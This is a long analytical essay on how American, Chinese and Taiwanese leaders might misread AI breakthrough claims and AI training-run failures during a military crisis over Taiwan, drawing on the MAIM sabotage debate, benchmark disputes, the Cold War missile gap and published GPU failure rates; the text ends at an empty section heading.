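# How leaders might misread AI breakthroughs and failures during a Taiwan crisis

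## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

Governments in a crisis act on what they believe their rivals are doing, and those beliefs are sometimes wrong. Advanced artificial intelligence has created a new kind of event that they could misread. An AI company may claim a breakthrough that outsiders cannot check, or lose a large computing job to a fault that its own engineers cannot explain. Such events are hard to judge in normal times and would be harder to judge during a military crisis over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. Leaders in Washington, Beijing and Taipei would have to interpret the AI event and the military one at the same time, and decide whether they were connected.

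Suppose that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), begin live-fire drills around Taiwan. The PLA held a similar exercise, Justice Mission 2025, in December 2025. The Irish Times, in *China launches live-fire drills around Taiwan, simulating blockade of key ports* (2025), reported that the PLA moved army, naval, air force and artillery units into five zones around the island. On the second day of the imagined drills, the computers training a leading American AI laboratory's next model stop working. Engineers restart them, and they stop again. The cause could be a cooling fault, a software error or an intruder. Nobody at the company can tell which, and by evening the White House has heard about the stoppages.

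Officials in Washington now have two alarming reports and may be tempted to conclude that China has crippled an American AI project, to slow a rival or to keep the US government busy, while its ships are in position. Waiting for the engineers is risky because forces already mustered for a drill could switch to war in minutes rather than days or weeks, according to The Maritime Executive's *China Launches Massive Naval Drill Simulating Blockade of Taiwan* (2025). But the two events may also be unrelated, with the AI failure an ordinary computer fault and the drill one of many. Justice Mission was the sixth Chinese exercise around Taiwan since 2022, and President Trump dismissed it by saying that China drills there "all the time". The PLA staged another large exercise, this time unannounced, in November 2026, as Reuters reported in *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation'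 of Taiwan, officials say* (2026).

Unlike the Americans, Chinese leaders know what orders they gave the fleet. They should also know whether they ordered an attack on the laboratory, although one of their own services or a lone hacker might have acted without their knowledge. But they cannot see how the failure looks from Washington. If American forces go on alert, leaders in Beijing who know they ordered no sabotage may conclude that the United States has invented it as a pretext. They might even doubt that anything failed, since a laboratory that goes quiet could have moved its work somewhere secret.

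Taiwanese officials can watch the ships and aircraft closely but may know almost nothing about a computing site in, say, Texas. During Justice Mission, Taiwan's armed forces went on high alert and prepared rapid response exercises. The failure matters to Taiwanese officials mostly because of its effect on the US government, which might be too distracted to help quickly or angry enough to turn a drill into a war near Taiwan.

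In a second version of the scenario, an announcement replaces the failure. On the second day of the exercise, an American laboratory says it has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. No agreed test for AGI exists, so US officials may know little more than Chinese ones about whether the claim is true. Beijing could still take the announcement as a message timed to the exercise, or as a sign that China is running out of time to act over Taiwan.

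If a Chinese company makes the claim instead, officials in Washington may begin to see the exercise as the action of a government that thinks it has pulled ahead. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), cites a report that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were caught off guard. Officials who underestimated one Chinese laboratory might be quick to believe a claim from another.

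### Who claims Taiwan, and what the United States has promised

The dispute over Taiwan comes from the Chinese civil war. The Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026) gives the history. The Qing Empire took control of the island in 1683 and ceded it to Japan in 1895. When Japan lost the Second World War in 1945, the Republic of China, which then governed the mainland, took over Taiwan. In 1949 the Communist Party won the mainland and founded the People's Republic of China, and the defeated government retreated to Taiwan, which has since become a democracy of 23 million people. Xi Jinping, China's leader, says he will strive for peaceful reunification but will never promise to renounce force. Mint's *Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a Chinese government spokeswoman called Taiwan the "core of China's core interests", while Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, called it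 a "sovereign, independent nation".

The United States deliberately leaves open whether it would fight to defend Taiwan, a policy usually called strategic ambiguity. It "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, without endorsing it. In 1979 it switched diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing and announced the end of its defense treaty with Taiwan. Congress then passed the Taiwan Relations Act, now codified in the U.S. Code as *Taiwan Relations* (2024). The Act calls any non-peaceful attempt to decide Taiwan's future a matter "of grave concern", and it counts boycotts and embargoes as non-peaceful. American policy is to supply the island with defensive arms and to maintain the capacity to resist force or coercion against it, but the Act does not commit the United States to using that capacity.

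Presidents have also given Taiwan assurances. In 1982 Ronald Reagan sent Taipei six, including one that the United States had not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales to Taiwan. They do not bind his successors. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump said he had discussed arms sales with Xi in detail and had not yet decided on a major package. He added that the last thing needed was "a war that's 9,500 miles away", as AP reported in *Trump weighs Taiwan arms package after summit aimed at steadying US-China ties* (2026). According to the Greek outlet insider.gr, in *Τραμπ*, Xi asked him whether the United States would defend Taiwan. Trump declined to answer and told reporters that he was the only person who knew.

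Trump's secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told Congress the next month that policy had not changed. In November, Chinese state media reported that Trump had told Xi the United States "does not support" Taiwanese independence. That is the old US wording, and *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence* (IBTimes UK, 2026) distinguishes it from saying that the United States opposes independence, which is the statement Beijing wants.

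Because so much depends on the choice of a single verb, leaders in Beijing and Taipei have to infer American intentions from small signs. They could read a US response to a failed computing job as one of those signs, even if the US chose it for reasons that had little to do with Taiwan.

### Data centers, training runs and Taiwanese chips

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses computers and their power, cooling and network equipment. The largest AI sites hold many thousands of specialized processors that can work together on one problem. Engineers call such a group of processors a cluster. A training run is the weeks or months of computation that produce an AI model. During the run, the processors adjust the model's billions of internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples and goals its developers have set.

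"The AI project stopped" can describe quite different events. A power cut can shut down a whole data center, and the electricity company or the neighbors may notice. A training run can also fail while every machine is still working, because the calculation itself has gone wrong, and then perhaps nobody outside the company knows.

The processors tie all this to Taiwan. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design advanced chips but do not manufacture them. They rely on contract manufacturers, known as foundries, and above all on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to the Global Taiwan Institute (2026). TSMC held 72.5 percent of the whole foundry market, including older and simpler chips, in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung, in second place, held 5.9 percent (ANI, *TSMCs global foundry market share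 hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). A report covered by the Taipei Times (2026) tallied the world's AI computing power and found that nearly all of it depended on a single foundry in Taiwan. TSMC is expanding in Arizona. According to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, the Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term, and Taiwan has replied that such a shift is "impossible".

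When the PLA rehearses closing Taiwan's ports, it also rehearses cutting off the supply of AI chips, whether or not that is the purpose. Beijing has its own grievance about computing power, because on November 16, 2026, the US government issued new restrictions meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI computing through data centers abroad. Each side therefore has reason to suspect that the other considers AI and Taiwan together.

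This link is easy to overstate during a crisis. A blockade would threaten the clusters that companies hope to build later, but chips already installed in an American data center would keep working even if every port in Taiwan closed. Dependence on Taiwan helps explain why somebody might want to connect the two events in the hypothetical, but it is very weak evidence that they are connected.

### When sabotage becomes a policy proposal

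In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper argues that no great power would do nothing while a rival built superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It expects the threatened state to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and fear of sabotage to discourage anyone from making a bid for dominance. It calls this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The possible actions escalate from espionage, through covert interference with training runs, to physical strikes on data centers. The paper presents MAIM partly as a forecast and partly as a situation that states can make safer through agreed steps of escalation, better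 communication, inspection, and locating data centers away from civilians. It says that it does not advocate attacks, but critics think that the threats alone could start a war.

Whether or not MAIM is a good idea, open discussion of sabotaging AI projects as policy makes it easier to read a failure as sabotage during a Taiwan crisis. An official who hears that a training run has stopped no longer has to invent a motive and a method, because both have been published. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable enough to give cover to many cyberattacks. That unpredictability also means an ordinary fault can pass for a covert attack.

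Later work has made the suspicion harder to dismiss. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that MAIM does not require proof of who did the damage, because the risk of sabotage can deter even when the saboteur stays hidden. If that is right, a successful operation might look like an unexplained failure. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy lists possible Chinese actions, including paying local criminals to cut fiber-optic cables or damage grid connections, which also break without sabotage. He estimates a chance of about 60 percent that China would use actions like those on his list to delay American AI by at least six months if it expected to be left nearly powerless otherwise. He adds that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish once fighting over Taiwan had begun.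 Officials who fear that a military exercise is about to turn into fighting may reason in much the same way.

These are arguments about what states might do, and Delaney's figure is one analyst's estimate. They make sabotage plausible, but a president could not use them to determine whether sabotage stopped a particular cluster on a particular day.

### Two ways to be wrong, and four things to judge

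A misperception is a false belief about another state's actions, abilities or intentions. An American official who blames China when a broken pump shuts down a computing cluster is wrong about an action. One who believes a Chinese company's false claim to have built AGI is wrong about an ability, and a Chinese commander who mistakes a defensive alert for the start of an attack is wrong about an intention. Even careful people can misperceive when their evidence is poor.

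Attribution means establishing who or what caused an event, with a stated degree of confidence. Confidence can differ between parts of a finding. Investigators may be certain that somebody broke into a network, fairly sure that the intruder used tools seen in earlier Chinese operations, and quite unsure whether anyone in Beijing gave the order. The statement "China did it" combines these three judgments into one claim and omits the different levels of confidence.

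Until leaders know who or what caused an incident, they can mistakenly treat an accident as hostile (a false alarm) or a hostile act as an accident (a missed attack).

| | The cause was an accident | The cause was an attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaders treat it as an accident** | Correct: engineers look for the fault | Missed attack: the attacker is free to continue |
| **Leaders treat it as an attack** | False alarm: they may punish a state that did nothing | Correct: the remaining question is how to respond |

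Arnold describes a similar pair of errors in judging a rival's progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling high-end chips and conclude that it was pulling ahead, when it was actually preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might overlook a new model design that had put China in front. With the same evidence, a government can usually make one error rarer only by making the other more common. If it demands near-certainty before calling a failure hostile, it will raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks. How much evidence to demand depends on which error it fears more, and the three governments may differ. A false alarm in Washington could lead to a clash with China, which the Pentagon estimates has more than 600 nuclear warheads. If Taipei mistook an invasion for a drill, Taiwan could lose its self-government.

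The hypothetical leaves leaders with four judgments, and each draws on the ones before it:

1. **What happened in the AI event.** Did a machine fail, or did somebody make it fail? If the event is a claimed breakthrough, is the claim true?
2. **What the forces are doing.** The PLA may be training, or it may be mobilizing, which means bringing forces, reserves, transport and supplies to readiness for war.
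3. **Whether the two are connected.** An accident and an exercise can fall in the same week by chance. Even a real act of sabotage might be the work of someone with no interest in Taiwan.
4. **What to do meanwhile.** Leaders can wait, investigate, warn, raise the readiness of their own forces or retaliate, and their rivals will interpret whatever they choose.

In a real crisis, leaders may not be able to take these in order. If the ships off Taiwan could switch from a drill to a blockade within minutes, a president may have to decide whether to order an alert while engineers are still looking for the fault.

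## Checking a claimed AI breakthrough

A laboratory that announces a breakthrough usually publishes some evidence with it, such as test scores, a demonstration or a technical report. An adviser who has to brief a president on the announcement while Chinese ships are exercising off Taiwan can start from that evidence and ask five questions in order:

1. Who is making the claim, and what do they gain if people believe it? A company may be courting investors or customers, and a government may want to frighten a rival. A motive does not make the claim false, but it suggests which way somebody might have stretched it.
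2. What did they measure? Because there is no agreed test for AGI, a claim to have built it has to rest on something narrower, and the adviser needs to find out what.
3. Who checked the result? It might be the company's own staff, the people who wrote the test, a government institute, or nobody.
4. Can somebody else repeat it? If the company has kept the model to itself, outsiders cannot.
5. How soon could it change the military balance? Around Taiwan that balance could shift in days or weeks, and many real advances would take longer than that to matter.

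Public documents may answer the first two questions in about an hour. Independent testing could take weeks, which might be longer than the crisis allows. If the president wants an answer before testing is finished, the adviser can go straight to the fifth question. If the claim would make no military difference for a year even if it were true, nobody has to determine immediately whether it is true.

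Many claims of AGI might fall into that group. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that building AGI would not automatically make a state dominant. The state would still have to apply the system to particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes it would fail. New weapons also need factories and trained crews. Cyberattack is the main exception, since a model that can find and exploit software flaws needs neither.

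The answers should also help the adviser to tell four kinds of claim apart.

| Kind of claim | What has happened | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| True | The system does what the laboratory says | Outsiders with their own access get the same result, including on problems new to the developers |
| Exaggerated | The laboratory has a real result and describes it as more than it is | The score drops when testers change the conditions, or the fine print is narrower than the headline |
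| Misunderstood | The laboratory described the result accurately and other people repeated it wrongly | The original document contains a qualification that later accounts left out |
| Deliberately false | The laboratory knows that it has no such result | Internal records contradict the claim, or independent tests fail and the laboratory cannot explain why |

An exaggeration and a lie can look the same to outsiders, because the difference is what the speaker knew. Secrecy alone is weak evidence of lying, since a laboratory may have good reasons to withhold a dangerous model.

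### GPT-6 Astra and its two scores

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and Android Authority noted that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI. An adviser who wrote "OpenAI claims AGI" would therefore be slightly wrong. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in generating enthusiasm, since it was about to sell the model at two and a half times its predecessor's price.

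OpenAI claimed in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that built the test, did its own testing of Astra and published two scores on launch day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

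The difference came from the harness, the software that controls what a model can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two versions. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations so that earlier work stays available. The 62.7% run cost $26,098, and the 99.9% run cost $18,817. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", so how the software handled memory mattered more than how long the model reasoned.

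Both scores are genuine, but people soon misread them. OpenAI's results table placed Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a footnote said that Astra had run with OpenAI's own harness. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. The outlet admitted that its launch coverage had repeated the comparison without the caveat. The fair comparison, with both models on the Standard harness, is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large jump. Analysts could have known five weeks earlier that harnesses mattered this much, because OpenAI had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) in July.

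ARC Prize praised the result but declined to call Astra AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. Brockman also said that the US government had reviewed the model before release and asked for no changes. That is weaker support than it sounds, because The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) notes that the review is voluntary and expressly not a clearance.

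According to The Next Web, *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that the company had changed five figures after publication. The stated rate at which Astra made things up went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers saw a habit of re-running tests until the number improves, while an evaluation specialist said that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, using different tasks, gave Astra the same overall score as Sol. So within a day or two, an official could have found evidence from competent testers both for a revolution and for no general progress.

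Suppose an analyst put only the higher figure in an intelligence brief: "OpenAI's new system scored 99.9% on a test of general intelligence; the last one scored 7.8%." The president would probably conclude that AGI had arrived, and suddenly. With only the lower figure, the line might read: "The system scored 62.7% on puzzles that people can solve completely." That would be too reassuring. It omits that the same model, with settings open to any developer, almost completed the test and used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of the levels. A usable version has to be longer:

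The test's creators ran the model twice. Under the conditions they apply to every model, it scored 62.7%, compared with 7.8% for its predecessor. It scored 99.9% with memory features that OpenAI offers its customers. The creators call this a major milestone but do not claim that it is AGI. The test consists of puzzle games and has no direct military meaning.

The cybersecurity results in the announcement had more bearing on a crisis that might last a week. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. In OpenAI's own tests, with the usual safeguards off, it found and exploited two such flaws. The version on general sale refuses to do this, and OpenAI limited the full abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Officials in Beijing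 may well wonder whether that group includes the US armed forces. Breaking into software in a test is still far from disabling a particular air-defense network, but a Chinese adviser would do better to study the cyber results than the puzzle scores.

### What a rival government can see

Astra was a public product with published scores, but a government worried about a rival's AI would mostly be worried about unannounced work. Some of that work can be detected from outside. OpenAI said it trained Astra on more than 100,000 processors at its Stargate site in Texas. A foreign analyst could find a site that large in satellite pictures and estimate its computing power from the electrical and cooling equipment. The pictures would not show whether the machines were training a new model or answering customers' questions, or whether the new model was any good.

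Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that MAIM, a proposal to deter rivals by threatening sabotage, depends on seeing much more than chips and buildings. Those are unreliable guides to progress, which also comes from better algorithms and model designs, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. Progress may also come in bursts, so a laboratory could use a breakthrough before foreign intelligence understood it clearly. At least a dozen American laboratories work on advanced models, some at several sites, and a rival would have to watch them all. Spying could fill some of the gaps, but spying that reveals a rival's progress can also steal the means of catching up, and the rival may respond to it as theft. Arnold adds that a state that fears sabotage has reason to spread false information that makes its AI look less advanced. If he is right, leaders should not be reassured when a laboratory appears to be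 making little progress.

Arnold thinks that China can check American claims more easily than the United States can check Chinese ones, because security at American laboratories is lax. Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate, although many publish their models, which lets anyone test them. Americans tend to be most suspicious of what China has not published. In May 2026 Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times that people in the American AI world can hardly believe that China is not chasing AGI too, and wonder whether its talk of practical uses is a "fake out" to cover a secret program in the mountains. Most insiders, the newspaper reported, think Beijing's stated priorities are sincere, and leading Chinese companies have far less money and computing power than OpenAI. But failing to find a secret program is weak evidence that none exists, particularly for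 an official who already expects to be deceived.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. According to Arnold, they say that states must learn to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable ones, expect espionage against AI projects to be relatively easy, and hope that AI tools will one day help to verify dispersed work. Arnold replies that those tools do not exist and might arrive too late. A defender of MAIM could extend Hendrycks and Khoja's point that the mere risk of sabotage can deter, and argue that a government might hold back because its rival *could* be watching, even if the rival sees very little. This seems a fair answer to whether deterrence can work with poor information. It helps less once a crisis has begun, because a government that has poor information and is ready to strike may strike a project that posed no threat.

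### How Washington and Beijing reacted to Mythos

In the spring of 2026, both governments had to judge a model that hardly anyone could try. On April 7, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", including some in every major operating system (quoted in Bloomberg's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat*, 2026). Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to a small group of American companies so they could fix their software first.

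American officials acted before outside confirmation had spread. That same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting about the danger, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Anthropic had briefed the government, which may explain the speed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that within ten days the Treasury and other agencies wanted access. Britain's AI Security Institute provided some independent support. Its researchers said in May that a newer version could carry out cyberattacks that the earlier one could not, according to The Information's *Anthropic's Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It's Also a Budget Buster*.

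Chinese commentators mostly believed the claim too. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of their reactions, describes the mood as slightly grudging respect. One writer joked that Anthropic could now collect protection money. China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC worried that Mythos had found flaws in software that Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies use, and that Chinese firms, shut out of Anthropic's program, would have to find and repair those flaws alone. The views of Chinese leaders are harder to establish than those of analysts and journalists. TelecomLive's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* relays a *New York Times* report that a Chinese think-tank representative pressed Anthropic for access at a private meeting in Singapore, and that Anthropic refused. US officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request,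 and the White House National Security Council was alarmed. The request could have been an attempt to repair Chinese software or to obtain a weapon.

The United States and China held talks anyway. In 2024, at a meeting in Switzerland with a Biden administration delegation about AI dangers, the Chinese side had treated runaway AI as an academic worry and changed the subject to export controls. Two years later, officials told the Los Angeles Times, shared alarm over Mythos prompted the two governments to discuss an emergency channel before Trump's May visit to Beijing. The leaders told their representatives to set up further talks, and in September they agreed to create the AI incident channel.

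In August Chinese officials still believed that models like Mythos could be used as offensive weapons and were drawing up countermeasures, according to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*. They wanted a friendly atmosphere before Xi's visit to the United States in September, which is probably part of why they planned no immediate action. If the PLA had been exercising around Taiwan on April 7, Chinese officials would have seen an American company unveil a powerful hacking tool, refuse it to China, and share it with selected American firms while the Treasury secretary warned the banks. They might reasonably have asked whether the United States was preparing for a cyberwar.

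### Khrushchev's missile claims and the Berlin crisis

The closest precedent for judging a technological claim during a military confrontation is Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's boasting about missiles between 1957 and 1961. In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS truthfully announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The Soviet Union soon put the first artificial satellites, the Sputniks, into orbit. In December US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet missile program had extremely high priority and might already be a crash effort. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, traces the "missile gap" controversy, the fear that Soviet missiles were outpacing American ones, to that judgment.

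Khrushchev then exaggerated. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organized mass production of ICBMs. At the time he was pressing the Western powers, with a six-month deadline, over a German peace treaty that threatened their position in West Berlin. American, British and French troops held that part of the city, deep inside communist East Germany. Western leaders might have been more willing to give way if they believed they were outgunned.

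The CIA had only limited new evidence on Soviet missiles, but in June 1959 one of its papers accepted their mass production as fact. The US secretary of defense told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three missiles for every American one. That August, a panel of outside experts noticed a shortfall in Soviet test flights. It had expected 20 to 30 more by July, and there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the program was moving at a deliberate pace, and the intelligence agencies dropped the idea of a crash effort. But the projections they approved in February 1960 were still far too high, as Parkinson and Potter show by comparing them with the number of launchers that later analysis found.

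| Date | Actual ICBM launchers | Projected by the intelligence agencies | Projected by the Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Soviet leaders had decided to field only a few of their first ICBMs, which were cumbersome, while their engineers developed a smaller missile. But they kept testing the first one, and from this, the best evidence available, the analysts sensibly thought it likely that the Soviets meant to deploy it in large numbers. A test flight proved that the missile worked, but not how many the Soviets would build. Similarly, a high test score doesn't establish what a government can do with an AI model.

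When the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, presented lower estimates to senators in January 1960, Senator Lyndon Johnson was suspicious and wanted to know why the yardstick had changed. A week later one of Dulles's analysts, Roland Inlow, reported that nobody had yet identified a single Soviet ICBM launch site. This could mean that there were hardly any or that they were well hidden. A study group soon briefed Dulles on findings that contradicted the projections, according to a participant's memoir released by the Defense Department. In May, however, the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, one of the few means of looking for launch sites.

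Photographs eventually settled the matter, and *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird, 2013) credits the breakthrough to the U-2 and the Corona reconnaissance satellites. Several successful Corona flights began in the summer of 1961, when Khrushchev had renewed his pressure over Berlin. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, the new evidence clashed so badly with analysts' expectations that the June estimate remained cautious. Although the missile claims were unfounded, the Soviet military activity was real. In September the CIA's acting director sent the White House *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor* (Cabell, 1961), which described Soviet measures to display and increase military strength and show a readiness to use it.

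On September 21 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers able to hit the United States. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) also counted some 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most within reach of NATO targets in Europe. So Khrushchev had been bluffing about the size of his intercontinental force, but he did have many missiles that could reach Europe. The correction came more than two and a half years after his mass-production speech. It was possible because launch sites are large, stay in one place and took about two years to build. An adviser checking an AI claim would have perhaps a week and might have nothing comparable to photograph.

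The Air Force rejected the new figure and kept its own estimate of about 50 launchers. One of its reasons was that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". It inferred the missiles from Soviet behavior over Berlin, but Khrushchev had behaved that way with four launchers. An American official would make the same inference by treating Chinese ships around Taiwan as evidence that a Chinese laboratory's AGI claim was true.

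## Finding the cause of a training failure or data-center outage

When a training run fails, the laboratory may publish nothing, and its own engineers may not know what went wrong. In the imagined crisis, the American laboratory's computers stop twice during a PLA drill. The engineers would probably consider two failures in one afternoon normal, but an official who has never worked with such machines may take them for an attack.

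### Why large training runs keep stopping

In most large training runs, thousands of processors, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), each do part of the calculation, exchange results and wait for all the others before continuing. If one GPU fails, the whole job stops. Software or engineers then replace the broken machine and restart the job from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model.

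Faults that are rare in any one component become frequent in a system with many components. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that GPUs use to communicate, gives the example of network links that each last five years on average. Among 100,000 such links, one will fail about every 26 minutes (43,800 hours ÷ 100,000 = 0.44 hours).

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024), now mainly of historical interest, is the best-known record of interruptions during a large training run. It reports that a job on 16,000 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, GPU memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. Later papers often give the interval as 2.78 hours, but that figure also counts 47 interruptions that Meta had planned.

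Clusters have grown since then. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. If each server held eight GPUs, the usual number, the whole job had about nine interruptions a day. For 100,000 GPUs, the paper gives an average of one failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a much smaller cluster, cites an estimate of one failure about every 30 minutes for 100,000 GPUs.

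| GPUs in the job | Average time between failures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 3.1 hours | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| 32,000 | About 2.6 hours, assuming eight GPUs per server | Salpekar and colleagues |
| 100,000 | About 30 minutes | Estimate cited in *From Detection to Recovery* |
| 100,000 | 18 minutes | Salpekar and colleagues |

These figures are not fully consistent. If failures rose in proportion to the number of GPUs, the rate for 32,000 would imply one about every 50 minutes at 100,000, not every 18. Larger jobs may fail more often per machine, or the researchers may have counted different things. At either rate, two stops in an afternoon would be fewer than expected for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

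The significance of a stoppage also depends on how the system is designed. Salpekar and colleagues built one in which a failure takes a single group of machines offline while the others carry on training. A complete stop would be rarer and more worrying at a laboratory with a system like that. Because systems differ, the company's own failure log is a better guide than any published average, and an adviser should ask for it early.

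Chinese laboratories have the same problem. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted the incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. The most common kind, at 36 percent, was an error in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running GPUs. In another 17 percent of incidents, engineers had stopped the job on purpose to change the code or data.

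An intelligence analyst abroad could easily mistake a planned stop in a training run for a breakdown. Measuring the site's electricity use might not help. During the Llama 3 run, power consumption could swing by tens of megawatts when all the GPUs paused together, sometimes just because they were waiting for a checkpoint to finish.

Power and cooling caused few of the recorded interruptions. Cooling accounted for two of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues classified, and power supplies for three of the 419 in the Llama 3 run. A cooling failure that shut down a whole building would do far more harm than a failed GPU, but an engineer who suggests one on the first evening without evidence is guessing at an uncommon cause.

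### Faults that take days to explain

Engineers watch the loss, a measure of the model's errors that should fall during training, to catch calculations that go wrong while the machines keep running. Sometimes the loss jumps, or the calculation starts to produce invalid values that are not numbers. Bad data, a mistake in the code or a defective GPU can cause either problem. Wan and colleagues found four cases of invalid values in one month of large jobs at ByteDance. Three came from the equipment and its supporting software and one from the engineers' own code, but engineers could not tell which from the symptom alone.

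The hardest faults to find are silent data corruptions, in which a processor gives a wrong answer without reporting an error. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) studied such errors in small models under controlled conditions. The errors could cause brief jumps in the loss and lasting damage to the model's parameters.

Engineers tend to mistake faulty hardware for a software bug. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at ByteDance often spent days or weeks on the code and suspected the hardware only after running out of other explanations. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 percent of the defective GPUs. In one case, the engineers started ten training runs from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped in the first two, stayed normal in the next two, and jumped again in several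 later runs, but at different points. A coding error would usually appear at the same point each time, so they suspected a faulty GPU, and further checks confirmed it.

Silent corruption is fairly common at this scale. Google estimated that it happened every week or two while training its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours. On a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, that rate would produce about one incident every 19 hours.

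Diagnosis time depends on the kind of fault. ByteDance's engineers typically located a problem within 2 to 15 minutes when there was a clear error message. A job that froze without an error took them more than an hour and a half, and a case of silent corruption took over eight hours of testing. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions involving numerical errors to seven machines, in investigations that took from several hours to multiple days. They listed seven other interruptions as "unknown".

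These numbers allow a rough estimate of how often engineers face a real puzzle. At nine interruptions a day, the 678 in Meta's record would have taken about 74 days to build up. Seven bad machines and seven unexplained stops in that time make fourteen puzzles, or about one every five days. This is one job at one company, and the estimate assumes eight GPUs per server. But an official judging how surprising it is for a mysterious failure to coincide with a Chinese exercise should start from roughly five days. The 18-minute figure would make the coincidence look trivial, because it mostly counts failures that nobody would report to the White House.

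Diagnosis may be getting faster. Zheng and colleagues built a tool that repeats the failed calculation on different machines and looks for the first difference between the results. They say it cut diagnosis from days to under an hour. If an American laboratory had such a tool, its engineers might be able to tell the president on the first evening that the failure was linked to one GPU.

### Outages with ordinary causes

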